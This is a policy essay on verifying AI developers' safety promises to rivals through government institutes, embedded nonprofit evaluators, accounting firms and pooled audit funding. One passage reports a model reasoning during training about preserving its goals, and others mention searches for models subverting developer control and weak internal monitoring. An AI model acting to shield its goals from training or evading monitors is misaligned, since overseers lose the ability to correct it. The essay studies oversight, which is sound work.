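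The documents that developers must keep include a description of how they gathered and filtered their training data, which is close to the subject of Moonshot's claim. If Moonshot falsely told the AI Office that it had removed cyberattack material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data, it could face a costly penalty. It would face no comparable penalty for making the same statement on its company blog.

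The AI Office enforces European law and has no duty to check private promises between competitors. The AI Act also obliges it to protect trade secrets, so a developer would have to consent before a rival could see a finding. China's Data Security Law restricts giving data to foreign law enforcement bodies. That restriction only arguably covers a private evaluator, but it much more plausibly covers the AI Office, which can impose fines. The AI Office's enforcement powers are also only a few months old, so rivals have almost no record by which to judge how it uses them.

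### The international network

In November 2024, ten governments launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China was not among them. The group has since become the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and has published a list of key practices and open questions in measuring AI, according to NIST.

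The network's first joint exercise tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta, for general knowledge, a tendency to invent facts, and performance in several languages. Small differences in how the institutes ran a test could change the score. A later exercise tested AI agents, including how they handled fraud and sensitive information. These exercises help institutes get the same score for the same model, which an attestor needs when a promise depends on a score threshold. Neither exercise involved inspecting a company's records.

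Bringing China into the network would change its purpose for some of its supporters. One proposal, published in Just Security, is for close partners to test Chinese models together so that Beijing would find it harder to dismiss the resulting restrictions as American protectionism. A Chinese developer that read this would be unlikely to regard the network as neutral.

### What governments bring

Some safety checks require knowledge that only governments hold. For example, if a developer promises that its model can't help design a nuclear weapon, a private evaluator doesn't have the classified designs to judge the model's answers against. But a government can't show its evidence to a foreign rival, or even to most people in a domestic company, so its verdict comes close to the cheap talk in Kydd's models.

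The law also deters developers from lying to a government attestor in a way that a contract does not. Knowingly making a material false statement to a US federal agency is a crime, probably even when the company volunteered for the test. But governments can issue secret orders, which makes developers less willing to hand over anything sensitive.

Public funding means an institute does not rely on developers' fees, but it does not make the institute fully independent of them. The American and British institutes need developers to grant them access voluntarily. A developer that disliked its treatment could send its next model late or not at all, which gives these institutes some reason to avoid displeasing developers. The AI Office is better protected from this pressure because it can fine a company that refuses it access.

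### Between American developers

An American competitor's main worry about CAISSI would be favoritism. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* reports that in early 2026 the Pentagon declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" and effectively blacklisted it. In June the government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic disabled both models for all customers, according to DiMolfetta's *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order* (2026). The government later worked with the company to strengthen the models' security and restore access. Transformer describes the decision as the result of a struggle among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders, in which CAISSI's own tests seem to have had little influence.

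The government also delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it, so Anthropic was not the only company affected. Even so, Anthropic could reasonably wonder whether a government that had blacklisted it would report a breach by a competitor it viewed more favorably. OpenAI could be fairly confident that a clean report on Anthropic was accurate. These doubts concern the politicians more than the testers, and OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the center more money and support. A law could help by making the center harder to sideline. The AI Security and Innovation Act, a bill before Congress, would write the center's duties into statute and raise its funding to $20 million.

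For now, the British institute is probably the better attestor for OpenAI and Anthropic. It already tests both companies' models and has no obvious reason to favor either. Google DeepMind is a harder case, because its headquarters are in London and the British government has an interest in its success. Any of the three would also have to give the institute access to training records and permission to tell the other two what it found, neither of which it has now.

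Governments could also decide which private attestors qualify and let them review developers' files. The draft Great American AI Act would have the center license independent organizations to audit developers, and would require every frontier company to use one. Companies could ignore the auditor's recommendations, but rivals would know that someone other than the developer had vetted the auditor.

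### Between American and Chinese developers

No government institute looks acceptable to both the American and Chinese sides to examine private records. The American center and its Chinese counterparts each have a national allegiance. The British institute belongs to neither country but is much closer to the United States. It shares research and model testing with the American center under a memorandum, and a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, became its interim director in September 2025. Until 2026 it had published assessments only of American systems, and it produced its first standalone assessment of a Chinese model, Kimi K3, jointly with the Americans.

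The AI Office has the best claim to neutrality of the four, because the same law binds OpenAI and Moonshot and neither company chose the examiner. It might be able to settle a dispute over a safety report a developer had filed in Brussels. It could do much less to verify a promise about unreleased models, because a company can keep those models off the European market entirely.

### Mutual recognition

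The two governments could avoid admitting foreign inspectors if each country's institute attested for its own developers. CAISI would examine OpenAI, a Chinese body would examine Moonshot, and each country would accept the other's reports. No developer's secrets would cross a border, and the arrangement would avoid most of the legal obstacles to a visit.

This gives each reader the attestor it has most reason to doubt. In the earlier example, suppose an American reader thinks there is an 80% chance that the Chinese government controls the Chinese attestor. A clean report would then raise the reader's belief that Moonshot complied from 70% to only 73%, while the same report from a trusted attestor would raise it to 92%. A Chinese reader might well reason the same way about a CAISI report.

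Mutual recognition works better when the checks are shallow and the countries already cooperate. Under the Common Criteria arrangement, about 30 countries accept one another's security certificates for products such as network equipment. The members include the United States and many of its allies but not China. They automatically recognize certificates only up to a fairly modest level of assurance, and governments that need more generally do their own checking.

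American and Chinese institutes could still measure how much their results differ by running the same tests on Kimi K3.1 Pro and an American open-weight model, then publishing their scores on the same day. This would not require access to anyone's secrets, and the American center's reproduction of DeepSeek's GPQA-Diamond score shows that agreement is possible on at least one benchmark. Matching scores would give each side some confidence in the other's competence, but much less confidence that a Chinese institute that found the wrong dataset in Moonshot's office would report it to an American competitor.

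## Nonprofit evaluators inside American labs and across the border

Nonprofit evaluators are not part of any government, and a few specialize in measuring dangerous AI abilities. In autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let several outside groups, including nonprofits, work inside the companies. The terms are the best evidence so far of what a developer will show outsiders and how much it will let them tell others.

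### METR's team at Anthropic

METR, the Berkeley nonprofit that Amodei had named in September, tests models and reviews developers' claims about risk. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that the team's six members use company equipment, workspace and internal tools. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reported that Anthropic can require METR to remove sensitive material but can't veto METR's conclusions. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, which specializes in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture.

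METR published its most important findings on 5 November. Much of the work predated the October announcement, so it isn't a clean test of the new terms. The assessment ran from 12 August to 29 October and took the equivalent of two and a half full-time evaluators, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The evaluators held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, computing, headcount and AI use.

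They wanted to know how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's AI development. They concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. They guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

The main evidence they could publish was an index that combines many benchmarks. Anthropic's scores on it had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. With models from all developers included, the figure was 1.4. To explain the gap, METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'.

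Outsiders can argue about those figures, but METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". The redacted material includes the analysis of bottlenecks that might stop the acceleration, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026).

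### Checking what Anthropic had said about itself

A second METR document from the same day is closer to an attestation. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of 2. In the private version, it called a factor above 2 plausible (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). METR had access to the private version and calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

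Readers of the public report could not have known that the private one expressed less confidence. METR could tell them because it had seen both, and Anthropic did not use its right to redact the comparison.

METR had been harsher in May, when it found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support the conclusion that Anthropic's models posed a very low risk of catastrophe by automating research and development (METR, 2026). Among other problems, Anthropic had counted one missing survey response as a negative answer. METR still accepted the conclusion, mainly because of evidence from elsewhere, including its own tests of the model.

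A rival wondering whether METR is independent should probably give the May review more weight than the November estimate, because an evaluator under Anthropic's control would have had little reason to publish the review. The estimate is less awkward for Anthropic than it looks, because Amodei had been warning about the same acceleration. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) also reported that the company was preparing to sell shares, and investors may like rapid progress. A suspicious reader could add that both times METR criticized Anthropic's case but endorsed the reassuring conclusion.

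METR's reviewers acknowledged after a pilot review in October 2025 that they had taken many of Anthropic's answers on good faith, and that their methods would not withstand a developer trying to game the review. Employee-like access makes such gaming harder, because six people working in the building can notice things that nobody prepared for them to see, but it doesn't make the review a search for hidden training runs.

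### Redacting for fear of competitors

Anthropic told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". They were therefore meant to keep evidence from rivals such as OpenAI. Almost any audit between rivals would involve the same legitimate concern, so a rival can't expect to negotiate the removal of such redactions.

A rival could more realistically insist that the developer have no right to redact the answer to an agreed question. METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, so an evaluator could probably also publish a plain verdict on whether a developer kept a promise. METR also had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted something and whether a finding depended on it, and it published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Without the right to disclose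 redactions, an evaluator could not show a rival whether a thin report had been heavily cut.

The rival would still have to trust METR's account of what the missing evidence showed. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) notes that Anthropic gave METR both redacted and unredacted drafts of its risk report for the pilot. OpenAI could similarly ask that an evaluator of its own choosing read METR's full report on Anthropic and confirm that the cuts hid nothing that changed the verdict. Anthropic might well refuse, since it would have to trust one more organization with its secrets.

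Several developers have already trusted METR with access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR wrote a private report for each company, and each company approved what METR could disclose before the joint public report appeared. This arrangement is the closest the industry has to a shared attestor, although the companies agreed only to be assessed and did not agree to rely on METR's findings about the others.

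An organization holding that much is an attractive target. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers stole a key for using public models. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried but failed to reach internal data through an endpoint METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes nobody obtained sensitive information, but it called both incidents near misses and increased its spending on security.

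### OpenAI's four agreements

The groups that OpenAI chose in November have different jobs. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team that will look for models trying to subvert their developers' control. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will examine OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behavior, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. METR will study OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date. Goodfire, a company that analyzes what happens inside neural networks, will help monitor and debug training.

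| Evaluator | Scope | Terms that would matter to a rival |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Training, tests and internal use of models | Six people for four months; two public reports; limits on using what employees say |
| METR | Misbehavior in one large training run that OpenAI's own tests may have missed; provisionally, the monitoring systems as well | METR sets its own priorities, but only within the selected run and the agreed access |
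| Transluce | OpenAI's alignment tests, on a handful of models | Six weeks from early December; no published results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's own researchers, with some publication |

Under the terms that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but it may not request a cut simply because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can explain how the cuts affect its conclusions. Transluce has similar terms, and it will also send its unredacted report to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee could use that report to correct OpenAI, but Anthropic would learn nothing from it.

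Transluce also can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, though it will have access to at least one. So it could not publicly report that OpenAI had broken a promise about unreleased models, which is the kind of promise that matters most for a slowdown.

The rule on employee conversations is the most restrictive for an attestor. Apollo can't publish what employees say in them unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. Suppose OpenAI had promised to leave cyberattack material out of a model's training, and an engineer told Apollo that a second, unfiltered dataset had also been used. To publish this, Apollo would have to find the dataset itself or ask OpenAI to confirm the engineer's account. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how it limited the conclusions, but a rival could not tell from the refusal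 whether the engineer was right.

Many employees may never start such a conversation. NPR reported that OpenAI approves in advance which employees Apollo can talk to, and that if others approach the team, Apollo has to involve the company before discussing anything of substance. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of a safety research group called Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four groups seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the list, that no standards yet exist for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

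Recent events at OpenAI give employees another reason for caution. OpenAI fired Korbak, Wang and Balesni from its safety and alignment staff, and a week later they wrote to the company's oversight bodies in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They said their dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak and left people unsure what they could still discuss with outside safety groups. Their account is only one side of a dispute. But an attestor depends on insiders to volunteer information it didn't know to ask for, and fear would deter them whoever is right about the firings.

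Mowshowitz welcomed the program because it was voluntary and the partners were credible. But he concluded that it did not meet Altman's September pledge of employee-like access, and that OpenAI appeared to be retreating from that pledge. Transluce also calls the access "not comparable" to an employee's. Mowshowitz thought Goodfire's role looked a lot like contract work, and cited a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire turned the idea down. Its work may make OpenAI's models safer, but a rival could hardly accept a supplier and former takeover target as a neutral attestor.

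A rival would currently learn more from Anthropic's arrangement with METR than from OpenAI's with Transluce, mostly because METR's people can look around inside the company. The comparison is a little unfair to OpenAI because the two programs are at different stages. Anthropic had worked with METR on several reviews over the previous year, while Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow their pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027.

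### How independent METR is

Four days after Amodei's September essay, Gyges (2026) asked *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* and answered no. Some of the evidence comes from METR's own disclosures that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from Constellation, a shared research center that hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with similar ties to a client would have to withdraw from the audit.

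METR accepts no payment from AI companies but does accept free use of their models, which Gyges values in the millions of dollars. It also recently received $10 million from a program at RAND, a research organization, which got the money from Coefficient Giving, a large funder of nonprofit AI work. According to Gyges, Coefficient's main funders are investors in Anthropic, and its former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Gyges suspects that Coefficient always meant the $10 million for METR, but admits having no proof.

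Axios also reported on evaluators' ties to effective altruism, a movement that seeks to do the most good and treats AI risk as one of its main causes. People in this field also often change employers. Before joining OpenAI, Korbak worked at Anthropic, Wang led a team at Britain's AI Security Institute, and Balesni helped found Apollo, which now examines OpenAI. OpenAI evidently sees the problem, since its rules for assessors include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods.

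These ties matter differently to each rival. If METR leans toward Anthropic, OpenAI has a reason to discount METR's approval of Anthropic, but not its criticism. Anthropic could believe METR when it cleared OpenAI, because an evaluator that favors Anthropic would not want it to be cheated. This is the one-sided honesty in Kydd's models. An evaluator devoted to slowing AI down might instead excuse a small breach by either company to keep a slowdown agreement alive.

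METR's defenders can point to its published criticism of Anthropic and its habit of disclosing its own conflicts of interest. Gyges relied on those disclosures and praised METR's candor. METR also has other funders. It reported in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, so it is unlikely to need any one developer's money, but it does need developers to give it access. I think Gyges's point that Anthropic could remove METR is stronger than the point about tokens, because an expelled evaluator would lose the access that makes its opinions worth reading.

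METR's defenders usually answer doubts about it by saying that few others have the skill. In the earlier worked example, an honest attestor that missed 60% of violations was no more useful than a capable one with a 50% chance of being controlled by the developer. On those numbers, replacing METR with a less skilled but independent firm would help only readers who think METR would more likely than not clear Anthropic whatever it found. OpenAI has also invited METR in, so it presumably doesn't think this.

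### Staff time and money

METR's accounts of its work give a rough idea of what inside investigations cost. One employee spent three weeks in early 2026 looking for weaknesses in Anthropic's internal monitoring, and found several. In October METR published the results of a similar exercise at OpenAI, which took two people three weeks. The assessment of Anthropic's acceleration took about 28 weeks of staff time. Assuming a researcher costs $500,000 a year with overheads, the three jobs cost roughly $29,000, $58,000 and $265,000, not counting free tokens.

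None of those jobs was a search for deliberate concealment. A team of six that stayed for three years, as an AAL-3 audit might require, would cost about $9 million at the same rate. Donors could pay for that, but finding the people would be harder. Gyges puts METR's whole staff at about 35, and METR would need 36 people to provide a team of six to each of the six companies in the White House Accord.

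### Testing Chinese models without permission

An American or British nonprofit can test a Chinese open-weight model without an invitation. In October 2026, Apollo reported in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* that the Z.ai model occasionally reasoned, unprompted, about how its actions during training would shape future models. It seemed to be protecting goals it believed its developers wanted. Apollo warned that the same reasoning could preserve bad goals.

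Z.ai had no right to redact this subtle finding about its model, and a reader in Beijing who distrusts Apollo can look for the same behavior. But Apollo can't tell from the weights how often such reasoning occurred in Z.ai's actual training, whether the company noticed, or what it did about it. Apollo's agreement with OpenAI covers training records that would help answer those questions about OpenAI's models.

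Outside tests can also mismeasure a model. In November 2025 METR estimated that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking had about a 50% chance of completing software tasks that take a skilled person 54 minutes. METR ran the model through a third-party hosting company, whose settings can lower a score. To use such a score to check a promise about a threshold, the two sides would need to agree on the test setup beforehand.

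A nonprofit could also briefly train the published Kimi K3.1 Pro on hacking examples. If its hacking skill then jumped, that might mean the model had learned the material before and the removal was shallow. It might equally mean that a model good at programming learns hacking quickly. The test could give an American rival grounds to ask Moonshot for its records, but it could not replace them.

### Evaluators in China

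Concordia AI, founded in Beijing in 2020, is probably the closest Chinese counterpart to these groups. It is a social enterprise that advises on AI safety and says it has no government affiliation or funding. In November 2025 it launched a platform that tracks risks in models from 15 developers in China, the United States and Europe. The platform compares American and Chinese models, mostly on what a user can observe from outside.

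Shanghai AI Laboratory, which wrote a risk management framework with Concordia in 2025, has more researchers and computing power but also much closer state ties, since the city government backs it. In July 2025 it published tests of Chinese and American models in seven areas, including cyberattacks, deception and self-replication. No model crossed the laboratory's "red lines", which mark intolerable risk. Most reached the lower "yellow line" for persuasion, and the laboratory could not rule out that most had reached it for biological and chemical risks. It reported bad results for Chinese models as well as American ones, which is mildly encouraging, but an American company would still see it as a state-backed competitor.

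Access is also unequal. American evaluators can download the weights of Moonshot's flagship model, while Chinese evaluators can usually reach the best American models only through services that the developers control. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer those services in China, and Anthropic has barred majority Chinese-owned companies since September 2025. Anthropic could therefore cut off a Chinese evaluator whose results it disliked, but Moonshot couldn't do the same to METR once METR had downloaded the weights.

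### A nonprofit that both countries could accept

In 1986, American scientists working with a nonprofit set up seismic stations near a Soviet nuclear test site, which is a precedent for private groups monitoring across a rival country's border. An AI evaluator would need much closer access to what it monitors than a seismometer does.

A joint attestor would need staff whom both sides trust, probably including senior people from each country, and none of them could own shares in a developer. American export law could stop its Chinese staff from seeing controlled source code, and Chinese secrecy law could make questions from its American staff risky. If each half of the team could examine only its own country's companies, a joint attestor would have little advantage over two separate ones.

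Donors are nearly as difficult. Many of the people with the money and interest to fund this work own part of an AI company, as Coefficient's funders do with Anthropic. In China, large technology philanthropists such as Tencent build models themselves. An endowment paid in advance by donors from both countries would at least keep any of them from threatening to withdraw funding over a bad report.

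The organization would have to obey secret orders from the country where it was legally based. If it had an office in the United States or China, that country's laws could compel it to cooperate, and registering elsewhere would not exempt the staff who worked there. Chinese officials would also have to approve the evaluator before Moonshot could, because China's law on foreign nonprofits, in force since 2017, requires such groups to register an office with the police under a Chinese sponsor or work through a Chinese partner on temporary projects.

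The two evaluators would need matching access terms. If METR could walk around Anthropic's offices while a Chinese team got six weeks with selected models, neither government would call the exchange fair. Both developers would also have to give up any right to redact the verdict itself.

No existing nonprofit comes close to meeting all of these conditions. METR has the skill and has worked inside AI developers, but the five it lists as past partners are all American or American-owned. METR also works with the British institute, belongs to a NIST consortium and a California cybersecurity task force, and gives technical help to the EU's AI Office. Although these ties are respectable in San Francisco, people in Beijing would see them as allegiance. Concordia has fewer obvious state ties than Shanghai AI Laboratory, but it is subject to Chinese intelligence law and is not known to have examined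 any developer's private records.

METR and Concordia could still run parallel tests on open-weight models, as the government institutes could. If they published every disagreement, developers in both countries could see how each group behaves when a result embarrasses its own side.

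## Accounting and consulting firms as auditors of AI developers

Nonprofit evaluators have few staff, and six companies now need auditors. On 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the Trump administration's name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of checks. Each company should control the risks of its models, an internal team should test those controls, and an independent external auditor or evaluator should also assess them. An independent committee of the board should receive reports from the other three layers.

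The Big Four accounting networks (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) are natural candidates for external auditors of AI developers. They employ about 1.5 million people and already check whether companies' internal controls work.

The accord set no dates, but the companies agreed on some in December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). Each company is to hire an external auditor by 31 December. By 31 January, each is to have minimum internal standards for its safety controls and will aim to convene the board committee. A company can therefore pick its auditor a month before it needs the standards the auditor would apply, and before its independent directors have met to discuss the matter. There is no deadline for the auditor to finish.

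Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord doesn't define who may conduct an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could meet the same commitment with assessments of very different rigor. Patrick Sullivan of the audit firm A-LIGN, in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), also asks for rules, partly so that careless auditors can't undercut careful ones. Schellman and A-LIGN both sell such audits, so they would probably gain from rules that kept cheaper competitors out. The objection to the accord is still correct, because a developer free to choose its auditor will tend to choose the most lenient one that its customers will believe, as in Lerner and Tirole's model.

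The accord as it stands would give a rival little assurance. The external auditor assesses a company's own controls and reports to that company's board, and nobody has to tell the other signatories what the auditor found. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, notes that the White House announced no enforcement mechanism. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, complains that developers can define the scope and scale of their own oversight. But the signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and they could use those meetings to write common audit terms and agree to share verdicts.

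Accountants would be good at some parts of such an audit, such as tracing Moonshot's cleaned dataset to the training run behind Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is much like tracing a payment through a ledger. Deciding whether a text teaches hacking takes a different kind of expert. Desai likewise distinguishes technical evaluators from assurance professionals, and says neither is automatically qualified to assess every aspect of an AI system.

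### Accenture's work for Anthropic

Anthropic had chosen the consulting company Accenture as an evaluator before it signed the accord. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced on 18 September that Accenture would work inside Anthropic to evaluate its models, conduct alignment assessments and test safeguards. Faculty, a specialist AI business that Accenture agreed in January 2026 to buy, leads the work. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for this work. Accenture's shares rose 7% in extended trading, according to Reuters' *Anthropic, Accenture To Invest $2 Billion in AI Model Evaluation* (2026).

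In this auditee-pays arrangement, the examined company chooses and pays its examiner. Anthropic said in the announcement that pooled or government funding would be better but that neither exists yet (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*). Accenture also has the largest deployment of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. In December 2025 the two companies announced a joint business group and plans to train about 30,000 Accenture staff to use Claude. Accenture sells consulting work built on Claude to other companies.

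These ties would almost certainly disqualify Accenture from auditing Anthropic's accounts, though no law sets comparable rules for safety audits. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American share markets, doesn't consider an auditor independent if it has a material business relationship with its client. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 also stops auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audit. Congress passed it after the collapse of the energy company Enron, which had paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for audit work and $27 million for other services in a single year.

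Accenture has a reason to be lenient with Anthropic because it earns money when companies adopt Claude, and they might hesitate to do so if Accenture reported that Anthropic had broken a safety promise. But Accenture also announced a partnership with OpenAI in December 2025, so it has more interest in AI products succeeding generally than in Anthropic beating OpenAI. Each rival should therefore discount a favorable report from Accenture on the other.

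Accenture's size makes it a little more independent, because its yearly revenue is about $70 billion and losing Anthropic would hurt it much less than losing a main client would hurt a small evaluator. But it plans to spend at least $1 billion on evaluation, and only a handful of developers could buy enough of that work for it to recoup that spending. An auditor with so few possible customers would be reluctant to get a reputation for being difficult.

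### The Gujarat experiment

The best experiment on who should pay an auditor concerns factory pollution. In Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, many plants must hire a private auditor to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan worked with the regulator to change that system for about half of 473 plants and compared them with the rest over two years.

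At the plants in the reformed system, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent technical staff later visited a random sample of plants and repeated the auditors' measurements. In the second year, an auditor's pay also depended on its accuracy.

Under the ordinary system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates (soot and dust), but the repeat measurements put the true figure at 59%. Many of the auditors' readings fell just under the limit. Under the reformed system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard, and the plants then cut their pollution. Auditors who worked in both systems at the same time reported more truthfully at the plants in the reformed one, so the gain came from changing the auditors' incentives rather than from finding more honest auditors.

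By those figures, the ordinary auditors caught at most about one violator in eight. In the earlier worked example, a clean report from such an auditor would raise a rival's confidence in a developer's compliance from 0.70 to only 0.72. If the reforms cut false clearances of violators by 80%, a clean report would raise that confidence to about 0.93, roughly the same as a clean report from an honest attestor. The comparison is loose because the 80% figure covers several pollutants, but it suggests that the payment system can matter as much as the choice of auditor.

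The experiment tested the reforms as a package, so it can't show which one caused most of the effect. Some of the reforms would be harder to copy in a market with six clients.

| Reform in Gujarat | What it would involve for six AI companies |
|---|---|
| Random assignment | With three approved auditors taking two companies each and a new draw every year, an auditor would have a 70% chance of entering any given company within three years. Each auditor would soon know most of the rivals' secrets. |
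| Fixed fees from a central pool | The companies could pay into a common fund. Somebody neutral would have to run it and approve the auditors. |
| Repeat measurements | Repeating a training-data audit could take months, and a second outside team would see the developer's secrets. |
| Pay for accuracy | A second team would first have to establish the right answer, which is harder for a loosely worded promise than for a smokestack. |

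The small number of clients also makes dishonesty harder to detect. Researchers in Gujarat had readings from hundreds of plants and could see that suspiciously many fell just under the limit, but six audit reports a year would be too few to show such a pattern. Each developer is also a sixth of the market, so an auditor has a stronger reason to please it than a Gujarat auditor had to please any one plant.

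The Gujarat regulator could also penalize a plant that broke the rules, whereas the accord gives nobody that power over a developer.

### Alternatives to auditee pays

Central payment is the easiest reform to transfer to AI. Brundage and colleagues think that having companies pay their own auditors is a problem for independence, and they want the industry to explore other ways of funding audits. A pooled fund would be fairly close to the Gujarat model. It would work only if companies also stopped choosing their auditors, because an auditor paid from a pool would still want the client to pick it again the next year.

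Government funding would remove that problem too, but the government would then choose the auditors, and Anthropic has reason to worry about how this administration would use that power. Insurers or investors could pay instead. They want accurate reports because they lose money if a developer causes a disaster, but they may not care whether the developer kept a promise to a rival if breaking it is unlikely to cost them anything.

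In an agreement between two developers, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, each could pay for the other's audit. The developer relying on the report would then be the auditor's customer, and an auditor that wanted more work would have a reason to look hard for breaches. It might look too hard, or exaggerate trivial breaches. A fixed fee and an agreed definition of a breach would reduce that risk, and each developer could keep the right to reject an auditor with ties to the other developer.

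Paying the auditor from an American fund would probably not reassure a Chinese developer. Moonshot, for example, would care less about who paid the fee than about which country's people read its files. The Big Four accounting firms have offices in both the United States and China, and their structure might help address that concern.

### One name, many national firms

A Big Four "firm" is a network of legally separate firms, mostly owned by their own partners in each country. A coordinating company in Britain sets common methods and controls who uses the name, but it doesn't audit anybody and has limited power over the members. In 2023, for example, EY's global leaders abandoned a plan to split off much of its consulting business because the American firm objected.

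In principle, an accounting network could give each side a local examiner it trusts. KPMG's American firm could examine OpenAI while KPMG's Chinese firm examined Moonshot, using the same checklist. Neither company would need to show its files to foreigners. The member firms also have some reason to watch each other, because they share a reputation. After prosecutors charged Arthur Andersen's American firm in 2002, member firms in other countries broke away or joined competitors within months.

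However, this would be mutual recognition between private firms instead of government institutes, with the same weakness that each reader would have to rely on the other country's examiner.

The Chinese member firms have a strong national allegiance. Since 2012, Chinese rules have required Chinese citizens to lead them and have limited the share of partners with foreign qualifications. The government can also seriously harm them. In September 2024 it suspended PwC's mainland firm for six months and imposed penalties of 441 million yuan (about $62 million) over its audits of the property developer Evergrande, whose main unit had overstated its revenue by hundreds of billions of yuan. The penalty may well have been deserved, but a firm that has seen a competitor lose half a year's business would find it hard to refuse an official who wanted a particular finding about Moonshot.

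The Chinese side would see the same problem with the American firm, since American regulators can also end its business. Under the two-attestor rule, both firms would examine each developer. The network would give them a shared method and existing working relationships, but it would not provide a neutral examiner.

### The dispute over Chinese audit papers

American and Chinese regulators have already disputed whether one country's inspectors may check the other's auditors. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects firms that audit companies listed in the United States, including firms abroad. Its inspectors read audit papers, the notes and evidence behind an auditor's opinion.

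For years China didn't allow this. In 2009 its securities regulator and its agencies for state secrets and archives required auditors of Chinese companies listed overseas to keep their working papers in China. Auditors needed approval to send them abroad, and Chinese regulators were to lead any foreign inspection in China.

When the SEC began investigating suspected fraud at Chinese companies listed in America, the Big Four's Chinese member firms refused to hand over their audit papers, arguing that under the rules their partners could go to prison for doing so. In January 2014 an SEC judge ordered a six-month suspension of all four from auditing American-listed companies. The suspension never took effect, and a year later the firms settled for $500,000 each and agreed to supply papers through the Chinese regulator. That gave the SEC a way to get documents for particular investigations, but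 the PCAOB still couldn't carry out ordinary inspections.

Luckin Coffee, a Chinese chain listed in New York, disclosed in April 2020 that staff had invented around $300 million in sales. The scandal prompted Congress to act, and the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act became law that December. It bans trading in a company's shares if the PCAOB can't inspect its auditor for three years in a row, which Congress later cut to two. In early 2023, about 250 Chinese companies worth roughly $1 trillion in total had American listings, so both the companies and Beijing had a lot to lose from a ban.

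On 26 August 2022 the two sides signed an agreement. According to the Americans, the PCAOB alone would choose which firms and audits to inspect, and it could see complete, unredacted audit papers and interview anyone involved. The Chinese regulator emphasized that the Americans would get the papers through Chinese officials, who would also take part in the interviews. Inspectors could view certain sensitive material, such as personal data, but would not automatically get a copy.

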